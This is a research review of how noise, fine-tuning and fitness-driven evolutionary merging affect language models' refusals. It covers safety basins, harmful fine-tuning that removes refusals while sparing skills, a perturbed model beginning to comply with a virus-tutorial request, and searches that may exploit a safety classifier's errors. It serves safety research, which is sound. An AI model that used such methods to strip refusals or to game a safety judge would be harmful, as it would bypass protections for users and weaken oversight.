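People who evolve language models use "mutation" to mean either adding random noise to the weights or training the model further. Models often still refuse after a fair amount of random noise, but a little training can remove their refusals.

### Noise and training as mutation

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, use noise in a search called GENOME. They start with ten low-rank adapters, each trained for a different field on Gemma-2-2B-it, a small safety-tuned chat model. Mutation changes an adapter's weights $w$ to

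$$w' = w + m \odot \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The mask $m$ picks each weight with probability 0.2, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.001$. In each generation, a model has a 30% chance of mutating. When Zhang and colleagues removed mutation from the fuller version of their method, its scores on three benchmarks fell by about 5% on average. None of their 12 datasets tests refusals.

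Adding noise to an adapter has a different effect from adding it to the model's weights. The layer's weight matrix is $W_0 + BA$, so adding noise $E_B$ and $E_A$ to the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ changes it by $E_B A + B E_A + E_B E_A$. The size of that change depends on the values in $B$ and $A$, so adapter noise with $\sigma = 0.001$ isn't comparable with noise of the same $\sigma$ added directly to every weight.

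*EvoMerge* (Jiang, 2024) uses further training instead. In each generation, it merges pairs of models by spherical interpolation and then mutates the children by preference tuning. After five generations, a search that began with two 7-billion-weight models reached a benchmark average of 74.83, compared with 74.74 for the better parent. The paper is a short first draft and doesn't test refusals either.

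### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured how far random changes can move a chat model before it stops refusing. They drew a random direction $d$, moved the weights $\theta$ along it, and recorded the attack success rate $S$ at each point:

$$f(\alpha) = S(\theta + \alpha \hat d), \qquad \hat d_i = \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert}\,\lVert \theta_i \rVert$$

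The second formula scales the random change in each layer $i$ to the same length as that layer's weights. At $\alpha = 0.1$, every layer therefore moves by a tenth of the length of its weights, which makes models with large and small weights comparable.

The experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, which all initially refused at least 95% of harmful requests. At each point, the model responded to the first 80 prompts of AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. A keyword search counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

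In all four models, the attack success rate stayed flat near the original weights, then jumped almost in a single step. Peng and colleagues named the flat region the safety basin. It was wider in the 13-billion-weight Llama-2 than in the 7-billion-weight one. Scores on three multiple-choice knowledge tests changed gradually over the same range, and some peaked a little away from the original weights.

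Sample responses from Llama-2 along one direction show what happened outside the basin.

| $\alpha$ | Simple arithmetic question | Request for a tutorial on making viruses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |
| −0.25 | Correct answer | Fluent, begins to comply |
| 0 | Correct answer | Refuses |
| 0.25 | Calls the question unclear | Refuses |
| 0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |

On the negative side, the model stopped refusing before it lost its ability to do arithmetic, while on the positive side the order was reversed. The dangerous case was −0.25, where the model was still competent and willing to help with a virus. At ±0.5 its output was gibberish, which the keyword search would still count as a successful attack.

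To compare models, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE:

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-a,\,a)}\big[S_{\max} - S(\alpha)\big], \quad \text{subject to } S(\alpha) < S_{\max}$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $S_{\max} = 100$, this score is the percentage of requests that don't get through, averaged over evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ and three random directions. Llama-2 scored 85.3, Mistral 82.0 and Vicuna 77.4 (73.3 in another of the paper's tables). Removing the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) from an earlier Mistral model lowered its score from 74.1 to 20.8.

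Taken literally, the condition on the right excludes every point where all attacks succeed, so a narrow basin with steep sides could score as high as a wide one. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure.

### Larger models and other abilities

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on newer chat models and found basins for maths, coding and general knowledge too, so a flat region with a steep edge is not unique to refusals. They attribute the difference from Peng and colleagues' results to scoring. Peng and colleagues' knowledge tests used the probabilities of the answers, which shift smoothly, while Chen and colleagues checked whether the written answer was right. A model can assign an answer a lower probability and still give it.

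The relative widths still matter. In their Llama and Qwen models, the safety basin was about as wide as the general-knowledge basin, and the coding basin was narrower. In their Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower than the general-knowledge basin. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that a maths merge damaged refusals in Mistral but hardly affected them in Llama or Qwen, although the two teams used different Mistral models.

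Of six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with half a billion weights, had no clear basin, and the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) offers one reason why noise can look harmless in large networks. A wider network spreads a random change of fixed total length over more weights, so each weight changes less and the effect on a layer's output shrinks. This can't fully explain the Qwen results, because Chen and colleagues scaled the noise per weight, so its total length grew with the model.

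The basin's shape is better supported than its exact width. For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper describes perfect safety scores up to noise of 0.001 per weight. Elsewhere it reports that over 90% of directions leave safety unchanged at 0.01, a scale at which the same model's coding score had already dropped to zero.

### Where noise weakened refusals sooner

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, found no flat region at the noise levels they tried. They added Gaussian noise to every weight of two safety-tuned chat models and scored the responses in three ways. The table gives attack success rates in percent. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

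| Model and noise level | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 10.7 | 8.3 | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, 1 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 16.3 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, 1.5 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 21.7 | 13.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, 2 | 16.7 | 22.3 | 28.3 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2-7B, none | 29.7 | 30.7 | 33.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, 1 | 31.4 | 32.7 | 33.1 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, 1.5 | 30.2 | 33.8 | 35.9 | 13.9 |
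| Qwen2-7B, 2 | 24.9 | 39.0 | 39.9 | 22.1 |

On Llama, all three scorers show a gradual rise in successful attacks. On Qwen at the highest noise level, one scorer shows fewer successful attacks than before and the other two show more.

The noise levels have no stated unit, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 would destroy a language model's weights, so the levels can't be compared with Peng's or Chen's scales. Perplexity gives a rough idea of how strong the noise was. Even the weakest noise raised Llama's perplexity by a quarter, so these models were already damaged in general. A flat region may exist below that level. Llama also started with more successful attacks here than in Peng and colleagues' test, which used different prompts. Requests that a model only just refuses are probably the first to succeed.

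An extreme case from the same paper shows how much the scorer matters. Liu and colleagues compressed Qwen by rounding its weights and internal activity to 4 bits, which wrecked the model and raised its perplexity above 3,000. The attack success rate was 100% by the refusal-phrase test, 72% by Llama Guard 3 and 0% by the HarmBench classifier. Peng and colleagues had confirmed their basin with Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Llama Guard. Their check is reassuring up to an $\alpha$ of about 0.4, where the model they tested still wrote fluently, but not further out.

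### Random and trained steps of the same length

A 7-billion-weight model can change in 7 billion independent directions. If only a few of them affect refusals strongly, a random step hardly moves the model along those few. Peng and colleagues give the typical cosine similarity between two random directions in $n$ dimensions as

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

In a model with 7 billion weights, a random step typically has only about 0.00001 of its length along any one direction. If a step of length 1 in a particular direction switches refusals off, a random step would have to be around 100,000 long to go equally far in that direction, and a step that long would ruin everything else the model does. Even if a million directions affected refusals, only about 1.2% of a random step's length would lie among them.

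Training calculates which changes to the weights reduce the error on its examples, then makes those changes. A hundred independent random steps of equal length typically leave a model only ten step lengths from where it began, whereas a hundred training steps towards the same goal can add up to a much greater distance.

To compare directions on Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues rescaled each one to the length of the random noise and moved the model along it.

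- In the worst direction that an optimiser could find, every ability collapsed at the smallest step they plotted.
- The direction towards Qwen's official long-context version behaved much like a random one.
- Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, gave a narrower basin.
- Ten training steps on harmful examples gave a direction in which safety collapsed quickly, while maths, coding and general knowledge held up about as well as under random noise.

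The last case shows that a change can be almost harmless to a model's skills and still remove its refusals.

Chen and colleagues also prove a lower limit on performance after any fine-tuning. If a model scores $p$ on average under noise of size $\sigma$, then after a change of total length $L$ it still scores, again averaged over that noise, at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{L}{\sigma}\Big)$$

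where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They call the guarantee loose, and a calculation with their own example shows how loose. With $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.003$, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 once $L$ reaches about 0.004. The noise itself has a length of about 250 in a model of this size. Fine-tuning that changed each weight by only 0.0001 would have a length of about 8, where the formula guarantees practically nothing. The limit is so low because it has to hold even in the worst direction.

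Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, mapped the basin along two chosen directions. One was the difference between the chat model and its pretrained version, and the other came from harmful fine-tuning. The model stayed safe over a long distance in the first direction but only a short one in the second, so they call the basin narrow. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with a penalty on changes outside the first direction. When a tenth of the 1,000 training examples were harmful, 4.0% of responses were unsafe with the penalty and 17.6% without it. Accuracy on the new task was 84.3% in both cases, so the model didn't need the dangerous part of the change to learn it.

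### Harmless training data can weaken refusals too

Training on a few harmful examples is enough to remove most of a model's refusals. After Peng and colleagues trained Llama-2 on ten of them, it complied with 85% of AdvBench's 520 harmful prompts. Most people who fine-tune a model don't intend to weaken its refusals, but training on harmless data can also do so.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two safety-tuned chat models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. They chose the examples by gradient size, which measures how strongly each example pushes the weights to change.

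| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B: VISAGE | Attack success (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: VISAGE | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 78.5 | 2.1 | 67.7 | 3.2 |
| Medium gradients | 65.5 | 5.8 | 59.3 | 4.9 |
| Random choice | 57.0 | 12.7 | 52.8 | 9.8 |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4 | 48.9 | 15.1 |

Every selection weakened refusals and lowered VISAGE. The examples with the largest gradients did the most damage. Many of these ask for a very short answer, such as a category label, where a chat model would normally write several sentences. The researchers set the range $a$ separately for each model, so their VISAGE scores aren't comparable with Peng and colleagues'.

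They then trained adapters on four harmless datasets in turn, covering general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, attack success on AdvBench was 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.6% for the newer Qwen3-4B. Training only on the 20% of examples with medium-sized gradients reduced these rates to 10.2%, 18.3% and 6.0%. A random 20% helped much less, so training on less data explains only part of the improvement. Limiting the size of every gradient also helped little, lowering the Qwen2.5-7B rate only to 31.2%. Such a limit shortens the training steps without changing their direction, which again suggests that direction matters more than length.

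Harmless fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2 gave unsafe responses to only 2.4% of harmful requests after training on harmless data alone.

The lost refusals may also be recoverable. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' losses on 330 harmful examples before and after fine-tuning. The correlation was above 0.99 in four models and about 0.8 in the other two, while on ordinary text it was 0.55 at most. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour without erasing it. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because it would stay as high if every harmful answer became more likely by the same amount, which could turn refusals into answers. Successful repairs are better evidence. The researchers' method reduced harmful responses to 3.0% or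 less in all three models they repaired, and Farn and colleagues restored much of the lost safety by blending a fine-tuned model with its original.

### What the basin implies for a merged model

If both parents are inside the same safety basin, and the straight line between them stays inside it, their plain average is inside it too. But we can learn little about that line by measuring the basin in random directions, because the line follows the difference between the two parents' trained weight changes.

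Peng and colleagues came close to testing a merge when they mapped the plane through three models: the original Llama-2 chat model, a copy trained on 100 harmful examples, and a copy trained on those examples plus 100 safe ones. Every point on that plane is the original plus some amount of each copy's task vector, so the map effectively shows possible merges. The copy trained only on harmful examples ended up outside the basin, while the other stayed inside. A similar map for two parent models fine-tuned for ordinary skills would be more useful to people who merge models, and it would take little more work than the tests they already run.

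Two safe parents can still produce an unsafe child if the coefficients are large. Suppose a safety-tuned base has a refusal score of 10 and refuses a certain request as long as the score is at least 4. Two harmless task vectors each lower the score by 4, and their effects add up. Each parent scores 6 and still refuses, but a child that combines both vectors at full strength scores 2 and no longer does.

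| Model | Refusal score | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 | Yes |
| Either parent | 6 | Yes |
| Child, both coefficients 0.5 | 6 | Yes |
| Child, both coefficients 1 | 2 | No |

The average stays between its parents, while the full sum goes beyond both of them and over the edge.

If the base is a raw pretrained model and only one parent refuses, the basin lies around that parent, and the base and the other parents may be outside it. Whether the child refuses depends on how far the merge moves from the safe parent. Along the line from raw Llama-2 to its chat version, Peng and colleagues found that attack success stayed low for some distance around the chat model, so mixing in a little of the raw model's weights did not make it unsafe.

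Repeated mutation adds another risk in an evolutionary search, because the search keeps the changes that raise its score. If some of those changes also weaken refusals, they can accumulate over the generations much as training steps do, even if each is too small to have a noticeable effect on its own. Without selection, random changes would largely miss the few directions that affect refusals.

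## Selection: what an evolutionary search keeps

An evolutionary search automates the choice of how much of each parent model to use in a merge, which people otherwise make by trial and error. It makes hundreds of merged models, tests them and keeps the ones with the highest scores. Whether refusals survive therefore depends heavily on what the score measures, and most published searches measure only skills.

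### Searching over a few merge settings

In each generation, the program makes a batch of candidates, scores them on the same questions, keeps the best and combines those into the next batch. Searches differ mainly in what they combine. Some vary a handful of merge settings, while others recombine the models' weights.

In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) merged a Japanese model with two maths models, all fine-tuned from the raw pretrained Mistral-7B. They used DARE-TIES and varied two settings for each parent: its merge coefficient and the share of its weight changes to keep. Each candidate was therefore a list of six numbers.

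They chose these lists with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which draws each candidate $x$ from a normal distribution:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(m,\ \sigma^2 C)$$

Here $m$ is the current best guess, $\sigma$ is how widely the search looks around it, and the matrix $C$ describes which settings to change together. After scoring the batch, the program moves $m$ to a weighted average of the best candidates:

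$$m \leftarrow \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, x_{(i)}$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th best candidate, $\mu$ is the number kept, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. It also adjusts $C$ so that lists resembling the successful ones become more likely, as *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (2024) explains. With six settings, the default batch size is nine, so Akiba and colleagues' budget of 1,000 trials allowed about 110 generations.

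The fitness function was accuracy on 1,069 maths problems in Japanese. An answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. On 250 separate problems, the best child solved 52.0%, while the parents solved 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%. DARE-TIES with standard settings reached 35.2%.

Skills outside the fitness function also changed, some improving and others declining. The child averaged 70.5 on nine general Japanese tests, compared with 66.1 for the Japanese parent, but it scored 65.7 to the parent's 72.1 on the test of whether one sentence follows from another. Refusals could also have gone up or down, but Akiba and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't cover alignment. Because the base was a raw model, any refusals had to come from the parents' task vectors.

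Bayesian optimisation is an alternative to CMA-ES that builds a statistical model of the scores to choose which settings to try next. Song and Zheng describe it as competitive while needing far fewer trials when only the merge coefficients vary. It still doesn't select for refusals if they don't affect the score.

### Recombining whole models

In a search over settings, the program builds every child directly from the original parents, so even a model in the hundredth generation comes from a single merge. Damage therefore can't build up from one generation to the next, as it can when children become parents.

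Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Fusion By Evolving Weights of Language Models*, call their version Evolver. For each model $\theta_i$ in the population, it picks two others at random and adds a multiple $F$ of the difference between them:

$$\theta_i^{*} = \theta_i + F\,(\theta_{r_1} - \theta_{r_2})$$

Each weight of the child then takes the new value with probability $Cr$ and otherwise keeps the old one. The child replaces $\theta_i$ only if it scores higher on a set of development questions. (Du and colleagues call the first step mutation, but the change comes from other models, which makes it a form of crossover.)

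If the models share a base, the base cancels out of the difference and the step adds $F(\tau_{r_1} - \tau_{r_2})$, so Evolver subtracts task vectors as well as adding them. If $r_2$ is the only model trained to refuse, the child moves away from refusing, and it still replaces its parent if its score improves. Du and colleagues tested mostly small models such as RoBERTa and T5 on tasks such as emotion classification, where refusals don't come up.

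GENOME, the search by Zhang and colleagues, makes its first population by blending pairs of its ten adapters at random. It then picks parents with probability proportional to their fitness $f$ and gives the better one more weight in the child:

$$w_{\text{child}} = t\,w_1 + (1-t)\,w_2, \qquad t = \frac{f_1}{f_1 + f_2}$$

If the parents score 60 and 40, the child is 60% the first parent. After mutation, the program keeps the top scorers and fills the remaining places by another draw weighted by fitness. Without mutation, every child would be a mixture of the ten original adapters, so the search would have only nine free numbers even though it works on whole adapters.

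Blending adapters also dilutes each parent's change more than the formula suggests. GENOME blends the adapters' thin matrices $B$ and $A$ separately, not their product $BA$. The child's change is therefore

$$t^2 B_1A_1 + (1-t)^2 B_2A_2 + t(1-t)\,(B_1A_2 + B_2A_1)$$

In an even blend, each parent's own change counts for a quarter instead of a half, and the rest comes from pairing one parent's adapter matrices with the other's. If refusals depended entirely on one adapter, a single crossover could weaken them more than plain averaging would. In GENOME, though, most refusals should come from the safety-tuned base model, which the search leaves unchanged.

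The fuller version, GENOME+, adds a step called succession that moves every model towards the best scorers and away from the worst. This could move the other models away from a safety specialist, because a model trained mainly to refuse would probably be among the worst at maths.

### Why refusals need to count towards the score

An evolutionary search reliably preserves refusals only if the fitness function rewards them or something that accompanies them. Otherwise, they may survive by luck or because every candidate has them.

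A hypothetical search shows how refusals can disappear. It merges a chat parent, which supplies all the refusals, with a maths parent. Suppose the maths score is $40 + 40\lambda_m - 10\lambda_c$ and the refusal rate is $100\lambda_c - 20\lambda_m$, where $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_m$ are the coefficients of the chat and maths parents. Raising either coefficient then slightly lowers the measure that the other raises.

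| Child | $\lambda_c$ | $\lambda_m$ | Maths score | Refusal rate (%) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation: A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 48 | 72 | 60 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 58 | 48 | 53 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 68 | 24 | 46 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.5 | 57 | 20 | 38.5 |
| Second generation: E, halfway between B and C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 63 | 36 | 49.5 |
| F, a step beyond C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 73 | 12 | 42.5 |

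A search that scores only maths keeps B and C, discards A, and then finds F, which is the best at maths and the worst at refusing. The refusals disappear because the chat parent's changes make models worse at maths, not because the search favours harmful answers. If the search scored the average of maths and refusals, A would rank first.

If those changes had no effect on maths, the search would not favour any particular value of $\lambda_c$, and how much the child refused would depend on chance. If they improved maths, the refusals would survive as a side effect. M2N2's image generator kept its ability to follow English prompts in this way, although the search scored only Japanese ones.

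Skill tests also contain only harmless questions, so they count every refusal as a wrong answer and give a child model no credit for correctly refusing harmful requests. A search based on such tests may therefore reduce overcaution, but it can't distinguish a helpful model that refuses harmful requests from one that complies with them.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and argues that testing systematically rewards capability over safety whenever safety is missing from the fitness function. That holds only where safety lowers fitness, as in the table. The survey also calculates that losing 1% of safety compliance per generation compounds to a 40% loss after 50 generations ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that something causes the same loss in every generation. A search that rebuilds each child from the original parents doesn't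 compound its losses this way.

Evidence of such a loss of refusals comes from training, though not from merging. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three small chat models on problems the models generated themselves, rewarding them only for solving the tasks. The models initially refused 96% to 99% of 520 harmful prompts. After 500 steps they refused about 70% to 75%, and most of the drop came in the first 200 steps. A search over six merge settings has far fewer ways to reduce refusals than gradient training, which can move the weights in any direction.

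Liu and colleagues then added a safety term to the training objective. They identified the internal features that contribute most to refusals, less than 2% of the total, and penalised changes in their activity. This rewards refusals indirectly, without scoring the model's answers to harmful requests during training.

### The first direct test

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, ran the same kind of search with and without safety in the score. They merged general chat models with specialists:

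- Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with MAmmoTH-2-7B, which specialises in science and maths
- Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical model
- Mistral and MAmmoTH with a third parent, WizardMath-7B

They tested each child on 1,733 unsafe prompts from BeaverTails and measured the share of answers that Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labeled safe. They treat safe answers as refusals, although a harmless but irrelevant answer would count too. On their own, Llama gave 97.9% safe answers, Mistral about 91.5%, WizardMath 80.0%, MAmmoTH about 65% and OpenBioLLM 48.3%.

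The search used Akiba and colleagues' method with model-generated data. For the expertise set, the specialist models wrote and answered up to 1,000 questions in their own fields. For the safety set, an uncensored model wrote 1,000 harmful questions, and the researchers collected refusals from the parent models. They dropped any question that no parent refused.

The score for each set is the average of minus the cross-entropy, which is higher when the child gives a higher probability to the recorded answers:

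$$L_r = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D_r}\big[-\text{CE}(f_{\text{child}}(q),\, a)\big], \qquad r \in \{\text{safety},\ \text{expert}\}$$

The first search maximised only $L_{\text{expert}}$. The second maximised

$$L_{\text{merge}} = L_{\text{safety}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{expert}}$$

with $\alpha = 0.3$. The second objective doesn't count refusals directly, but it rewards a child for finding its parents' refusals probable.

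For comparison, Hammoud and colleagues also tried a fixed grid of settings and reported the child with the best accuracy in the specialists' field. All values in the table are percentages. Accuracy is measured on science and maths for the first pair, on biology and medicine for the second, and on the ARC set of science questions for the three-parent merge.

| Parents and method | Safe answers: grid | Expertise only | With safety data | Accuracy: grid | Expertise only | With safety data |
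|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral + MAmmoTH, TIES | 72.7 | 61.6 | 78.1 | 53.7 | 52.0 | 54.2 |
| Same, DARE-TIES | 72.9 | 60.6 | 78.3 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Same, spherical | 75.1 | 71.9 | 77.6 | 53.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| Llama + OpenBioLLM, TIES | 89.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 | 74.1 | 73.2 | 73.6 |
| Same, DARE-TIES | 89.3 | 80.1 | 96.1 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| Same, spherical | 82.3 | 86.0 | 90.7 | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
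| Three parents, TIES | 76.5 | 49.1 | 76.6 | 59.2 | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| Three parents, DARE-TIES | 72.8 | 48.3 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 57.0 | 59.6 |

Adding safety data to the score raised the share of safe answers by between 5 and 33 points in all eight comparisons with the expertise-only search. The only drop in accuracy was from 74.0% to 73.7%, in one case on WinoGrande, a second test for the three-parent merges. This is good evidence that refusals survive better when the fitness function rewards them.

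The expertise-only search seems to have produced fewer safe answers than the grid because its synthetic questions were a poor basis for selection. Selecting for skill doesn't readily explain the drop, since the grid results were also selected for skill and usually had more of it. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced the synthetic questions with real exam questions for the Llama TIES merge, the search reached 89.7% safe answers, about the same as the grid. Adding real safety data raised this to 96.2%. Rewarding refusals therefore added about 6.5 points with real data and 16 with synthetic data.

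With spherical interpolation of Llama and OpenBioLLM, the expertise-only search produced a model that gave more safe answers than the grid's, 86.0% against 82.3%. Accuracy across the three merged models ranged only from 74.1% to 74.2%, while the share of safe answers ranged from 82.3% to 90.7%. Several blends were apparently about equally good at biology, so selecting for accuracy favored neither safer nor less safe ones. The result did not hold for Mistral and MAmmoTH, where the expertise-only model was 3 points less safe than the grid's.

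### Why three parents did worse than any one of them

The three-parent children from the expertise-only search scored 49.1% and 48.3% on safety, below even the least safe parent, MAmmoTH, at 65.0%. This is probably because Hammoud and colleagues used Mistral-Instruct as the base and subtracted it from the specialists. At least one of these, WizardMath, is a fine-tune of raw Mistral, as Akiba and colleagues note, and never had Mistral-Instruct's safety tuning. Its task vector therefore includes the negative of that tuning.

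Ignoring the trimming and sign vote in TIES, the merge works out as

$$\theta_{\text{child}} = (1 - \lambda_1 - \lambda_2)\,\theta_{\text{Mistral-Instruct}} + \lambda_1\theta_1 + \lambda_2\theta_2$$

With coefficients of 0.5 each, nothing of Mistral-Instruct remains. Larger coefficients give it a negative weight, so the merge pushes the child away from the safest parent. Refusals in the base are safe from dilution only when the other parents descend from that base. The paper doesn't give the coefficients the search found, so this explanation is untested.

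### Loss weighting, search length and other checks

Hammoud and colleagues varied $\alpha$, the weight on expertise relative to safety, in the search for the Llama TIES merge. Changing it made little difference up to 0.5. At $\alpha = 1$, which weights the two equally, safe answers fell to 88.9% and accuracy didn't improve. At $\alpha = 0$, the search scored only safety, and accuracy in biology was still competitive. So in this merge the two goals conflicted little, and a moderate reward for refusals was enough.

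A longer search had no clear effect.

| | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers (%) | 95.7 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| Accuracy in biology (%) | 73.2 | 73.6 | 72.2 | 72.8 |

Hammoud and colleagues conclude that more steps favour safety at the expense of accuracy, but between 200 and 300 steps safety fell and accuracy rose. Safety also varied irregularly with the size of the data sets, with 95.6%, 93.0% and 96.0% safe answers for 200, 500 and 1,000 questions. Differences of 2 or 3 points between single runs may therefore be due to chance, but this doesn't undermine the main result.

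They also tested LM-Cocktail, which sets each parent's coefficient according to how well that parent alone predicts the recorded answers, rather than by searching. Adding safety data improved its merges by only 1.5 to 3 points, possibly because the method evaluates the parents but never the merged model.

The study's two larger gaps are that it includes no jailbreaks and doesn't test whether the safer children refuse harmless requests. The accuracy tests are multiple choice, so they would probably miss most overcaution. Hammoud and colleagues also stress that at least one parent must already be safe, because the search has no other source of refusals.

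### What newer searches reward

Most later systems went back to scoring skills. In GENOME, a model's fitness is its score on 200 examples of the target task, and the 12 datasets cover areas such as maths, code and translation. M2N2 scored its language models on maths and shopping tasks.

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Family*, describe each merge of two parents by 14 numbers. These include separate mixing ratios for the attention layers, the feed-forward layers (which process each token on its own) and six blocks of the network. For every weight matrix $T$, the program combines the parents' changes as

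$$\theta_{\text{child}}(T) = \theta_{\text{base}}(T) + (1-r_T)\,\Delta_A(T) + r_T\,\Delta_B(T)$$

The ratio $r_T$ comes partly from the 14 numbers and partly from a measurement of how important each matrix is for reasoning. The search first filters candidates with a proxy score that takes little compute, so it doesn't have to build every model. Then it builds the most promising ones and runs reasoning benchmarks on them.

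The main child, with 27 billion weights, scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 85.5% and 86.2% for its parents. The search favoured attention layers from the first parent and feed-forward layers from the second. If refusals depend more on one type of layer than the other, this choice affects refusals, but none of the nine benchmarks in the main results would show the effect. The closest is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Kim and colleagues also used each evolved model as a parent of the next over three generations, so any unnoticed loss of refusals could carry over.

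*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus et al., 2026) evolves the test questions along with the models. A larger language model writes new tasks with automatic scoring, makes them harder or easier depending on how many models pass, and drops tasks that no model can solve. The search keeps the best model, along with others that do well on a different mix of tasks. A second language model removes any child model that writes gibberish. The selection step has no term for refusals, and the gibberish filter would not remove a model for fluently answering a harmful request.

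EvoPref, by Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *EvoPref*, is the exception. It evolves adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and gives each one three separate scores:

- helpfulness, from a model trained on human preferences
- harmlessness, from the safety classifier Llama Guard 3
- honesty, from 100 TruthfulQA questions

Its measure of harmlessness counts harmful answers, not refusals as such, so only the helpfulness score counts against a model that refuses everything.

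EvoPref compares adapters on each of the three scores separately rather than adding the scores together. One adapter dominates another if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. The search favours adapters that no other adapter dominates and, among those, the ones least like the rest. Harmlessness and helpfulness were negatively correlated across the evolved adapters (−0.67), so a search for helpfulness alone would probably have favoured less harmless adapters, much as in the made-up maths example.

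A typical EvoPref result answered 91.2% of 500 adversarial prompts safely, and the adapter chosen for safety answered 93.8% safely. DPO, a standard form of preference tuning, reached 89.2%. CMA-ES with a weighted sum of the three scores, in which harmlessness counted for 30%, reached 88.8%. These gains are modest, and Guo and colleagues don't list the starting Mistral model's score alongside these results, so it is unclear how much safety the search added.

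Rewarding harmlessness in this way doesn't make every surviving adapter safe. An unusually helpful adapter survives even if it is among the least harmless, because no other adapter dominates it. About a third of the final collection was of this kind, with harmlessness scores between 0.75 and 0.85. A developer still has to choose one adapter, and choosing the most helpful would undo much of the benefit.

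### Can a search overfit its safety prompts?

Once refusals are in the score, a search might find a model that refuses the test prompts but not similar requests. The simplest form of this is luck. Suppose 1,000 candidates all refuse 90% of harmful requests in general, and the search scores each on 200 prompts. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

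The best of 1,000 such scores would typically be about three standard errors too high, so the winner would appear to refuse roughly 97% of prompts. If each candidate were tested on 1,000 prompts, the winner would appear to refuse about 93%. In practice the error should be smaller, because candidates from the same search tend to fail on the same prompts. Testing the winner on new prompts removes this bias, which is why Akiba and colleagues kept their final maths problems out of the search.

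A search over a few merge coefficients has little room to overfit worse than that, because six numbers can't store the right responses to 1,000 prompts. Hammoud and colleagues' results support this. Their search used harmful questions written by a model, and the gains carried over to the BeaverTails prompts. The children were about as safe whether the search used those synthetic questions (96.0%) or real ones from the BeaverTails training set (96.2%). Searches that change individual weights have more freedom to overfit. EvoPref reduces this risk by drawing a new sample of 256 prompts in every generation.

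Testing on new prompts won't show that a search has exploited a judge's mistakes if the same judge grades the test. EvoPref uses Llama Guard 3 both to select adapters and to test their safety, so an adapter whose harmful answers the classifier misses would score well both times. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their automated scores capture alignment imperfectly. On HarmBench, which the search hadn't used, the adapter they chose for safety gave 91.2% safe answers, compared with 86.4% for ORPO, another kind of preference tuning. Hammoud and colleagues also used a single classifier, Llama Guard 2, both to pick out refusals for the search and to grade the final models.

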